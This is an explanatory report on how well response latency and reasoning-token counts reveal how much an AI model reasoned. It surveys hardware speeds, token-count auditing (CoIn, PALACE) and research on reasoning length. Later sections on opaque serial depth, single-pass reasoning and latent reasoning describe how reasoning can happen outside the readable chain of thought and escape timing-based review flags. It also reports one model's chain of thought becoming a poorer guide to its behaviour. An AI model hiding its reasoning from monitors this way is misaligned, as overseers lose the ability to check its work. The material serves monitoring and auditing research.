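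The Jetson's memory is about 40 times slower than the B300's, so reading the weights takes up a larger share of the time per token. On the Jetson, the model with 14 billion weights took about eight times as long per token as the one with 1.5 billion, which is close to the ratio of their sizes. An observer therefore can't work out the time per token from a model's size without knowing the hardware.

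Specialised chips could make a far larger difference. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, a company designing a chip that keeps a small model and its users' contexts in memory beside the arithmetic units. They estimate that the chip would give each of twelve users a token every 50 microseconds. By their estimate, that is 43 times faster than the B300 serving one user, which is when the B300 is fastest, and 110 times faster than the B300 serving twelve.

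Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, so these speeds come from simulations of its circuits. The comparison also uses two different models, because Exstill designed its own to predict text as well as Qwen3-1.7B. The chip would take an estimated 57 microseconds per token if it ran Qwen3-1.7B itself, and it would serve only one user. The researchers expect carefully tuned software on the B300 to cut the chip's advantage by about half.

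An existing chip reaches similar speeds. Taalas, another chip company, builds the open model Llama 3.1 8B directly into its HC1 chip and reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user. That is about 65 times the B300's speed on the same model, although Taalas stores the weights at lower precision.

The table shows how many tokens each system generates in ten seconds of decode.

| Chip and model | Users | Tokens in 10 seconds |
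|---|---|---|
| Jetson, 14 billion weights | 1 | 53 |
| Jetson, 1.5 billion weights | 1 | 420 |
| B300, Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 1,600 each |
| B300, Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 4,700 |
| Taalas HC1, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 170,000 |
| Exstill design, own model | 12 | 199,000 each (estimated) |

When a team at MIT compared reasoning models with people, it timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers did not time the models because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem. This is a good reason not to compare the times of models that run on different machines. Hardware matters much less when one model answers every question on the same machine, as on the Jetson, where almost all the variation in decode time comes from the number of tokens.

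### Generating several tokens at once

Some providers speed up decoding with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Each token takes less time when the large model accepts more of the draft. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated their chip as the drafter for five large open models and estimate that it would make those models up to 6.6 times faster for a single user.

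With speculative decoding, the time per token depends on what the model is writing. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Carlini and Nasr, who showed that easier tokens arrive faster and that an eavesdropper can use the timing to learn about an encrypted conversation. Suppose each pass of the large model takes 20 milliseconds and produces an average of four tokens for routine code and two for an unusual argument. Then 2,000 tokens of code take 10 seconds, and 2,000 tokens of the argument take 20. An observer who assumed the same speed for both would conclude that the argument had twice as many tokens.

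Parallel sampling can weaken the link between response time and token count even further. The system generates several chains of thought for the same question at once, then combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The user waits only for the slowest chain to finish, but the token count includes all of them.

Kubwimana and Huang measured a small reasoning model on the Jetson at 44 tokens per second for a single request and 21 tokens per second for each of 30 simultaneous requests. At those speeds, 30 parallel chains of equal length would take about twice as long as one chain run alone but contain 30 times as many tokens. An observer who assumed a single chain at 44 tokens per second would underestimate the total number of tokens by a factor of about 14.

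### A slower model with few extra tokens

*FinRetrieval* appears to show response time rising much faster than token use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 3.2 times as long to look up financial data with reasoning on, while no model's token use rose by more than 20%. If those were all output tokens, GPT-5.2's time per token more than doubled.

The totals almost certainly include input tokens. GPT-5.2 used a median of about 28,000 tokens per question, although each question asked for a single number. Without reasoning, the median response took 9.9 seconds, so the model would have had to generate about 2,800 tokens per second to produce that many. Most of the 28,000 were very likely input, since an agent processes its instructions and earlier tool results again at each step.

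At 20 milliseconds per token, the extra 21.3 seconds would be enough to generate about 1,070 tokens. That could be a large increase in output, but it would raise a total of 28,000 tokens by only 4%. The figures are therefore compatible with response time that is exactly proportional to output.

Additional lookups probably caused little of the delay, because the average number of searches for the right financial series rose only from 1.03 to 1.18 per question with reasoning on. The researchers published separate input and output token counts and the duration of every tool call, so anyone could subtract the tool time and test whether the remaining time tracks the number of output tokens.

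### Delays that look like thinking

A system can also make users wait without generating extra tokens. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (CHI 2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested how people react to such delays. They gave 240 people a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, which does not generate hidden reasoning before it answers. Some used it to create text or ideas, and others asked it for advice.

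Depending on the group, the first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. According to *The Edge of a Second*, a blog post about the experiment, the text then appeared at 25 tokens per second in every group. The model did no additional reasoning in the extra 18 seconds before the slowest answers, but an observer who converted the pauses into tokens at that speed would conclude that it had generated 450 more hidden tokens than before the fastest ones.

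NYU Tandon's blog post *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* reports that 140 participants noticed a delay. About 31% of them described it as the system thinking or processing, and about 45% considered it unimportant. Others suspected technical trouble, including one who waited 20 seconds and wondered whether his internet connection had dropped.

Participants rated the answers as slightly more thoughtful after a longer delay. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The 20-second wait frustrated some participants. Trust in the chatbot did not change significantly.

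Other research suggests that people interpret waiting differently depending on the setting. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of chatbots with visible thinking saw the time spent as a sign of effort. But *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites a study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when they came slowly. People therefore can't tell how many tokens a model generated from how thoughtful a pause seems.

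Tan and colleagues conclude that designers can adjust latency deliberately. A provider could add a pause to make its model seem more thoughtful, which would also inflate an observer's estimate of the token count, so a long wait does not prove that the model generated a long chain of thought. However, a provider can't deliver a token before the chip has computed it, so an observer who knows the fastest speed at which the provider can run the model can rule out a single long chain of thought after a short wait.

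### Checking the provider's count

If the provider reports a token count, there is no need to know the model's speed. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a reply from OpenAI's o4-mini to a problem about a ship. OpenAI reported 2,624 reasoning tokens, and the answer took another 326.

Customers have to trust the provider's count of hidden tokens, because the provider generates the tokens, counts them and charges for them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoIn* that a provider could overcharge by reporting a false number or by adding meaningless tokens to the reasoning. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens at a cost of $66,772, and calculate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% on a run of that size could add more than $12,000 to a customer's bill.

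CoIn is a method for an independent auditor to check the count without reading the reasoning. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. It converts every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a program that the auditor has chosen.
2. The provider turns each token's embeddings into a short code, known as a hash, that is practically impossible to reverse. It combines the codes in pairs until only one is left, and sends that final code to the auditor.
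3. If a customer doubts the count, they select some tokens at random. The provider reveals the embeddings of those tokens and the other codes needed to recalculate the final one. A mismatch suggests that the provider has made up tokens.
4. The auditor uses small neural networks to check whether the selected tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch meaningless tokens that the provider included in step 1.

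In tests where the researchers added fake tokens themselves, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. It also relies on the provider to cooperate and to calculate the embeddings. Wang and colleagues, some of whom helped create CoIn, object that such checks offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process.

Their alternative, PALACE, estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. The provider must first release some examples with their full reasoning, which the auditor uses to train a small language model, but it does not have to do anything during an audit. One version came within 33% of the true count for 87% of general questions, and for 59% to 62% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Some of these errors cancel out over many requests, so the estimated totals were off by only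 6% to 14%.

PALACE estimates how much reasoning a question and answer of that kind usually involve. If a model reasons for five times as long as usual and gives the same answer, the estimate stays the same. PALACE can therefore help a customer check a large bill, but it can't confirm that the model reasoned for unusually long on one request, which is what a review flag is supposed to detect.

Response time increases when the model generates more tokens for a given request, and the observer can measure it without the provider's help. If the answer streams, the observer can estimate the time per token under the same conditions from its speed. Suppose the 326 answer tokens from o4-mini arrive over about 3.3 seconds, or 100 per second. At that speed, the 2,624 reasoning tokens should have taken about 26 seconds. If the narrow thinking time is only 20 seconds, the model had time to generate only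 about 2,000 reasoning tokens, and the reported count is roughly 30% too high.

Such a gap could also arise without a false count, if speculative decoding worked better on the reasoning than on the answer or if the model generated several chains in parallel. The observer could repeat the comparison over many requests and ask the provider about a consistent difference, but could not prove overcharging from the times alone. A thinking time much longer than 26 seconds would be less suspicious, since a queue or an unrecorded tool call could cause it and the provider has no financial reason to report too few tokens.

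### When time can replace a count

Response time closely tracks the number of tokens generated when one known model runs on one machine for one user and produces a single chain of thought. Under those conditions, Kubwimana and Huang's decode formula was accurate to within about half a percent. But anyone with that much control over the machine can usually count the tokens directly. Estimating tokens from time is most useful to people without that control, and their estimates are less accurate.

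Outside observers can use time to detect large differences between requests to the same model if they keep the model version, speed setting and context length the same and use the narrow thinking time. Even then, other users can slow a request considerably. On the B300, going from one user to sixteen tripled the time per token, so a request that takes twice as long as another may not have generated more tokens. Alternating between the two prompts being compared and repeating each several times makes it less likely that a busy period affects only one of them.

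Measuring the speed of the streamed answer corrects for much of the variation in load, because the answer and the reasoning come from the same request. This does not work if the provider releases text in batches or at a fixed speed, as the chatbot in Tan and colleagues' experiment did. It is also unreliable for very short answers, which have too few tokens to time.

An observer can't tell from thinking times alone which of two models generated more tokens, or whether a model generated more on one provider's chips than on another's, without knowing the time per token in each case. If a model may be sampling several chains of reasoning in parallel, the thinking time and an accurate speed for each chain give only the length of the longest chain, so the observer needs a reported token count to learn the total.

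## Whether more reasoning tokens mean more reasoning

Even an exact count of reasoning tokens doesn't settle how much a model reasoned, because "reasoning effort" can mean the number of tokens, the amount of computation or the progress the model made on the problem. Suppose a model solves an equation in 500 tokens. On a second attempt at the same equation, it generates 2,000 tokens using the wrong method and gets the wrong answer. The second attempt took four times as many tokens and roughly four times as much computation, but made no progress toward the solution.

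Within one model, computation rises with the number of tokens because every token passes through the same layers, but the computation per token can differ widely between models. Leaving out attention, a model with 14 billion weights performs about 28 billion operations per token, and one with 1.5 billion weights performs about 3 billion. A 1,000-token chain of thought from the larger model therefore takes as much computation as one of about 9,300 tokens from the smaller.

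A model's progress on a problem is harder to measure than the length of its reasoning. Researchers have compared that length with the time people take on the same problems, which indicates how difficult the problems are, and with whether the model's answer is right.

### Human response times as a yardstick

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues made the first kind of comparison in the MIT study that counted tokens because processing time depends on hardware. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025. An earlier preprint of *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* covered four areas of reasoning, and the published version covers seven tasks:

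- arithmetic written in digits
- arithmetic written in words
- syllogisms
- judging whether statements are consistent
- relational reasoning, such as working out who is tallest from a series of comparisons
- judging what caused an event in a short story
- the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one

According to MIT News, arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while the ARC challenge took the most of both. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The correlation between the model's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 between tasks, using one average per task.

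To see what 0.57 means for an observer, take two problems of the same type and ask whether the one with the longer chain of thought is also the one that takes people longer. If the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the probability is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

If token count and difficulty have a correlation of r = 0.57, an observer who used token counts to judge which of two problems is harder would be right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Token counts therefore contain information about difficulty, but they are an unreliable way to rank two problems.

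The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points. It is also higher because averaging over many problems removes most of the noise and because the tasks range from simple sums to grid puzzles. Problem length may account for part of it too, although Arthur still found a relationship after correcting for length.

Other research has found that some models generate more tokens on easy problems than on hard ones. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers one such result, from a benchmark that had only 40 initial tasks and left out proprietary models because of the cost. Even if token counts perfectly matched the time people take, that would show only that the model generates more tokens on problems people find difficult, not that it needed the tokens.

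### The dispute over the match

PNAS published three critical letters about the study in 2026, and de Varda's team replied to each.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that researchers should change the length of the reasoning and observe the effect. They did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on six of the seven tasks, using five settings, one of which removed the chain of thought entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. If a model solves a problem equally well without its chain of thought, the tokens it normally generates add computation but little or no progress toward the answer.

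Vankov and colleagues also looked at 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model generated about as many tokens for both. They suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, so the model may have learned how long a solution usually is without learning to do more work when a problem requires it.

De Varda's team replied that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and reflects the main sources of difficulty in a problem. Hu and Wang, who draw on that reply, discuss another example from the dispute, in which a model reasons at length about 2 + 2. They attribute the length to a minimum amount of text that a model generates even for a trivial problem.

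A fixed minimum number of tokens per answer could reconcile the two sides. Suppose a model always uses 100 tokens to restate the question and check its answer, plus 10 tokens for each step of arithmetic. A one-step sum takes 110 tokens and a three-step sum takes 130. The count rises with every step, as de Varda's team would expect, but tripling the steps adds only 18% to the length, which could easily look like no difference in a sample of 12 sums. An observer therefore can't infer from twice as many tokens that a problem took twice as much work.

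In another letter, Yueqing Hu, who later wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* with Tianhong Wang, objected that the reasoning text may be "performative scaffolding", which influences the tokens that follow without describing how the model reaches its answer. De Varda's team replied that the text's length can reflect how much work it takes to solve a problem even if the text doesn't faithfully describe the process. De Varda had already told MIT News that the reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language.

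Hu's objection matters less for timing a model than for reading its reasoning, because timing uses only the reasoning's length. But it does mean that a thousand tokens that look like an argument may contain less argument than their length suggests. In principle, a model could even do useful computation while generating meaningless filler tokens.

In the earliest of the letters, Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. A bird and a car, for example, both take longer over a longer route, although one flies and the other drives. De Varda's team accepted that they had not shown a shared mechanism. They claim only that the problems that take people more time also take models more tokens, and they think this needs explaining. Dujmović's point isn't a problem for an observer measuring latency, who wants to know whether a model's tokens track its own work, whether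 or not it works like a person.

### What happens when the effort setting changes

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on how much a model is allowed to reason. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the ARC challenge because it depends on visual and spatial intuition. Each model's effort setting can be low, medium or high.

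The match hardly changed between levels. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every level, and the average correlation within tasks stayed between 0.51 and 0.52. The within-task correlation varied far more from task to task, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91.

Hu and Wang tested whether the setting made any difference by calculating Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. All three comparisons between levels gave factors of 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect as if it had one. By convention, even moderate evidence requires a ratio of at least three. With only 12 pairs of correlations in each comparison, the result is inconclusive.

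A larger problem is that the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning. In arithmetic, the models generated almost exactly as many tokens at the high level as at the low one, and the changes on other tasks were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang say in their methods that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. They nevertheless interpret this failure as a discovery that the setting acts as a ceiling on the number of tokens and that the model learned during training how many to use below it. That interpretation fits their data, but because the length hardly changed, the experiment can't show that the match would hold if the length changed more.

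Vankov and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness because it used the same settings on the larger of the two models. If the low, medium and high settings produce nearly the same reasoning, we would expect them to produce equal accuracy. The setting with no chain of thought avoids this problem, provided the model did not reason in the visible answer instead.

Hu and Wang's better evidence comes from arithmetic. They compared easier problems with harder ones in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carrying versus carrying, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. They ran each comparison on two models, in two formats (digits and words) and at three effort levels, for a total of 48 comparisons. The harder problems took more tokens on average in 47 of them, and the other was essentially a tie.

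The 48 comparisons are not independent, because the same sums recur at three levels that hardly affected the models' output. They are closer to 16 comparisons made three times, but the result is still consistent. The details also resemble human behaviour. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a significant effect of carrying in digits at all three levels. This is hard to explain if the model simply writes more about anything that looks difficult.

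Hu and Wang's conclusion that the effort setting is a ceiling may not apply to other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5 costs nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort when it makes a series of choices, and over 100 times as much at medium. The increase is so large partly because the model reasons very little at minimal effort, but a ceiling that the model seldom reached would not raise the cost that much. An observer has to keep the effort setting fixed, or find out what it was, before comparing two token counts.

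### Long reasoning that a model learned by imitation

Companies often make a cheaper reasoning model by distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate the output of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher usually learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tried many solutions and was rewarded for those with correct answers, while the student is trained only on finished examples.

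Hu and Wang describe earlier work by Hu and other colleagues in which the students still produced long chains of thought, but the average correlation between chain length and human response time fell from 0.64 for the teachers to 0.34 for the students. By the formula above, the chance that the longer of two chains belongs to the problem that takes people longer drops from 72% to 61%.

Vankov and colleagues' explanation is that models match human times because their training examples were longer for harder problems. If so, students should match human times nearly as well as their teachers do, because they were trained on teacher output that is longer for harder problems. The students match human times much less closely, so imitation probably explains only part of the match. Smaller models may be worse at judging which problems are hard, which would also lower the correlation.

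A distilled model may take as long as its teacher and generate as many tokens, even though differences in time and token count between its requests are a much weaker indication of how hard the problems are. If a provider replaced a model with a distilled version, an observer might be able to detect the change from the time per token, but might not from the length of the reasoning alone.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

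Longer reasoning can accompany lower accuracy. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of open reasoning models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They collected 25 responses to each question, sorted them by length into five groups, and calculated each group's accuracy. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.594 across the 32 combinations of model and question set.

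Longer responses were more often wrong, but the extra tokens did not necessarily cause the errors. Difficult questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so length and accuracy could be negatively correlated even if every additional token helped. Separating the two explanations requires comparing several attempts at the same question.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compares human and model responses from a public collection. Both people and models took longer on harder problems. But on the same problem, models used more tokens when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time when they got it wrong, perhaps because they gave up or guessed. This difference is a reason not to apply intuitions about people's thoughtful pauses to models.

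An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. They collected 48 responses to each question and chose an answer by vote, using either the longest half or the shortest half of the responses. The shortest half was more accurate in all eight combinations of two models and four question sets, by margins ranging from 0.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions to 10.6 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on one of the mathematics sets.

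A model that has not found a solution may keep trying new approaches, in which case the extra tokens are real reasoning even though it fails to solve the problem. It may also repeat itself or keep rechecking a correct result. Chen and colleagues cite research on such "overthinking", in which models dwell on irrelevant details or build on an early mistake. Response latency can't distinguish a new approach from a repeated check, because the tokens in both take the same time to generate.

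Response times show the same tendency. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six models on multiple-choice questions about oral and facial surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 seconds when it was right. Three other models were also faster when they were right, while GPT-4o and a quick version of Microsoft's Copilot showed no difference. A single response time is weak evidence of whether an answer is right, because the times overlap heavily. Half of o3's wrong answers took between 1.8 and 4.5 seconds, and half of its right answers took between 1.5 and 3.4. *How AI agents search* likewise found that search agents mostly took fewer steps when they answered correctly, but the differences were small and some agents showed none.

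More reasoning can still help, up to a point. Chen and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises with the length of the chain of thought and then falls, partly because errors accumulate. Chen and colleagues also found slight evidence of this pattern in their own results. Only 3 of the 32 correlations between length and accuracy were positive, and all three came from GPT-OSS-120B at its low effort setting, where the model may have stopped too early on some questions.

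### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that looks inside the model. Each token passes through every layer, and after each layer one can ask which token the model would generate if it stopped there. Sometimes the prediction hardly changes after the early layers, and sometimes it keeps changing until nearly the end. Chen and colleagues regard late changes as a sign of more thinking. They calculate the deep-thinking ratio as follows:

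1. After every layer, they convert the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token, using the same table that the model applies after its last layer.
2. They compare each layer's probabilities with those of the last layer. The measure they use, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
3. They find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less, and treat the prediction as settled there.
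4. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the stack, they count the token as a deep-thinking token. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, this means layers 31 to 36.
5. They divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of all tokens.

If 300 of the 2,000 tokens in a response settle in the last six layers, the ratio is 15%. Words such as "and" and "is" tend to settle early, while the answer and the tokens after a plus or equals sign tend to settle late. In one response, the answer "13" settled late when it first appeared and gradually earlier as the model repeated it, which would fit the model working it out the first time and copying it afterwards.

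The table compares the ratio with plain length and with self-certainty, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions favour some tokens over others.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Positive correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.594 | 3 of 32 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 29 of 32 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 30 of 32 |

The ratio predicts accuracy only slightly better than the other two measures. Length predicts accuracy almost as well as self-certainty does, but in the opposite direction, since shorter responses are more often right. Each correlation comes from just five groups of responses, so individual values can vary widely. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.718 on the science questions and −0.192 on one set of mathematics problems.

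Accuracy is also an odd test for a measure of effort, since people and models can work hard on a problem and still fail. A high ratio may identify responses in which more of the text contributes to the answer. It does not measure total work, because it ignores length. A 4,000-token response with a ratio of 10% contains 400 deep-thinking tokens, more than the 300 in the example above.

Using the ratio to select responses can save computation. Chen and colleagues calculated it from the first 50 tokens of each of 48 responses, kept the half with the highest values and chose the answer by a vote among those. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% with this method, compared with 92.7% with a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens.

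An outside observer can't calculate the ratio, because it requires the model's internal numbers after every layer. The observer can't infer it from response times either, because a token that settles in layer 5 still goes through all 36 layers in ordinary decoding and takes as long to generate as one that settles in layer 35. Two responses with equal token counts and equal thinking times can therefore differ in how much of their computation changed anything.

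### Comparing requests, tasks and models

Token counts are most useful for comparing requests to the same model, at the same effort setting, on the same type of task. For example, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) adapts a psychological test that measures how much longer people take to process pairings that conflict with their associations. It compares how many tokens a model uses for matching and conflicting pairings. Because the model and the form of the question stay the same, a difference in tokens probably reflects something about the pairing. Averaging over many prompts is essential, since one long response may only mean that the model got stuck.

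Comparisons between types of task are riskier. For two models, the table shows the average length of a response, calculated from Chen and colleagues' data, and the average accuracy of a single response.

| | AIME 2025 mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 6,400 tokens, 80.0% correct | 1,900 tokens, 69.9% correct |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22,400 tokens, 81.2% correct | 8,600 tokens, 66.9% correct |

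Both models used far fewer tokens on the science questions, although they got more of them wrong. Long calculations need many tokens, whereas a science question may depend on a fact that the model hasn't learned and can't work out by reasoning further. So a model doesn't necessarily reason longest on the problems it gets wrong most often. This is consistent with the high correlation between tasks that de Varda's team found, because they compared token counts with human response times, not with how often the model failed.

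Token counts are least reliable as a measure of reasoning when comparing different models. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking generated three and a half times as many tokens as GPT-OSS-120B for almost the same accuracy. The smaller model may only have needed more text to reach similar accuracy, so its higher count doesn't show that it reasoned more. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* treats this difference as a property of the model called token efficiency, which it defines as the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning relative to the solution.

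A review flag for long reasoning needs a separate limit for each model and type of task. With a single limit of 5,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B would trigger the flag on an average AIME problem, but it could spend 3,900 tokens on a science question, twice its usual number, without triggering it.

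## Reasoning that adds little or no measurable time

A flag for long reasoning can also miss reasoning that takes very little time. A model that immediately starts writing the right answer to a difficult question has a thinking time close to zero. It may have memorised or guessed the answer, but it may also have worked it out during prefill, or in a form that takes far less time than writing out the steps.

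### One pass through the network

A standard language model produces each token in one pass through all its layers. In every pass, the chip fetches the same number of weights and does the same multiplications with them. The pass that produces "the" therefore takes about as long as the pass that produces the answer to a sum. The time a pass takes can vary with context length and other users' requests, but not with the difficulty of what the model computes.

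A model can carry out several steps of reasoning in a single pass. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes work by Deng and colleagues, who gradually removed the written reasoning steps during a model's training. The resulting model solved over half of the arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K test with no visible reasoning. An observer who subtracted the reading time from its response times would have been left with only the time it took to write the answers.

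A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models could learn to plan several steps ahead without writing anything down when training rewarded them only for getting every step right. They learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested, but not nearly as far as the models in another study, where even small models planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass after training designed to build up the skill.

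*Think Fast* (2026), by Gould, Ward and colleagues, examines these limits by estimating time horizons for leading models that work without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimates are best read as lower bounds, because a different prompt or more training might bring out abilities that the test missed. The test also measures what models can do when they have to answer immediately, so a long horizon would not be evidence that they hide reasoning in ordinary use.

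### Passes that vary in length

Some networks can vary how much computation they use per token. With early exit, a model stops partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 method by Graves, in which a network learns how many steps to run on each input. A later system, CALM, stops when the model's confidence in its prediction is high enough.

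Looped models run the same layers several times. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) explains that a block of L layers run U times is as deep as a model with L × U layers, but needs the weights of only L. Some looped models, such as Nanbeige-4.2-3B, always run the same number of loops, so each pass takes the same time. The Ouro models have a learned gate that estimates after every loop whether to stop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which tested Ouro with one to four loops, reports that the gate learns to distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

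In such a model, the time per token could partly reflect the token's difficulty. If four loops take 20 milliseconds and a token needs only one, the model could produce it in about 5 milliseconds. In practice the saving is often much smaller. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites TIDE, a system in which 98% to 99% of tokens exited early but the running time fell by less than 10%. Speedups measured with a single user also tend to shrink when a server batches requests, probably in part because the server must still run the later layers for any token in the batch that needs them.

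### Opaque serial depth

The design of a network can limit how much reasoning is possible in a pass, even if timing can't show how much happened. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a readable step, such as a token of text.

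One can count the sequential steps in a network's computation by breaking it down into simple operations that take at most two inputs, such as addition or multiplication. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two results.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

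| Part | Operations | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiply, apply the activation function | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second layer | multiply, add four numbers, apply the activation function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Suppose the network runs ten times, with each output becoming the next input. If people can understand every output, the opaque serial depth is still 9, because each readable output ends one chain and starts another. If nobody can understand the nine intermediate outputs, the depth is 90, even though the computation takes the same time.

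For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest, with 1 billion weights, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. These are upper bounds, because someone may find a shorter way to compute the same function. Text length hardly affects them. Doubling the context adds 20 steps to the largest model's depth, because attention then needs one more round of additions in some layers.

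Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a version in 2026 that specifies which steps count as readable. At a readable step, the model must first have learned to imitate text or other human-understandable material, and it must still use essentially the same set of tokens with the same kind of meaning. Chains of thought that become garbled during ordinary training still count as readable. This makes the measure a less accurate guide to what people can understand, but a company can calculate the depth of a planned model before training it.

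Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard model:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂(vector length) + log₂(context length) + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000. If a model passed its internal vectors from one step to the next 1,000 times without producing text, its depth would be 1,000 times that of a single pass.

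A high opaque serial depth means that a model could reason in secret, not that it did. Llama-3-70B has the same depth whether it is copying a name or solving a puzzle. Observers who know a model's design can use the measure to judge how much reasoning could be hidden in a short thinking time, but they seldom know the design of closed models. Redwood Research says the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is a much poorer guide to what the model is doing than those of earlier OpenAI models. It says the cause is unclear, but a deeper architecture could be a significant part of it.

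### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

Latent reasoning replaces some or all of the written chain of thought with internal vectors. In an early method called Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into the first layer as the next input, without choosing a token. Each latent step still requires a full pass, which takes about as long as writing a token, so Coconut saves time only by taking fewer steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that extra steps made Coconut modestly more accurate, but its latency approached that of a written chain of thought.

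Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, save more time by producing several latent steps per pass. Their system answers spoken questions. It works as follows:

1. During training, the researchers divide written chains of thought into groups of four tokens and combine each group into one vector.
2. The model learns to predict the next ten vectors at once. It then processes all ten in a single pass, which can stand in for up to 40 written tokens.
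3. After each vector, the model estimates whether it has reasoned enough. When it stops, it writes the answer as ordinary text.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, with a bonus for reaching them in fewer latent steps.

AURAL was compared with the original model, which answers directly, and with a version trained to write out its reasoning. The times below are averages over 256 questions on one Nvidia H800 chip that handled one request at a time. The accuracy figures come from larger sets of questions.

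| | Direct answer | Written reasoning | AURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Reasoning | none | 1.099 s | 0.036 s |
| Time to first answer token | 0.050 s | 1.218 s | 0.103 s |
| Total response time | 1.384 s | 1.510 s | 0.322 s |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 23.4% | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Science knowledge (OpenBookQA) | 79.8% | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 66.7% | 68.1% | 66.0% |
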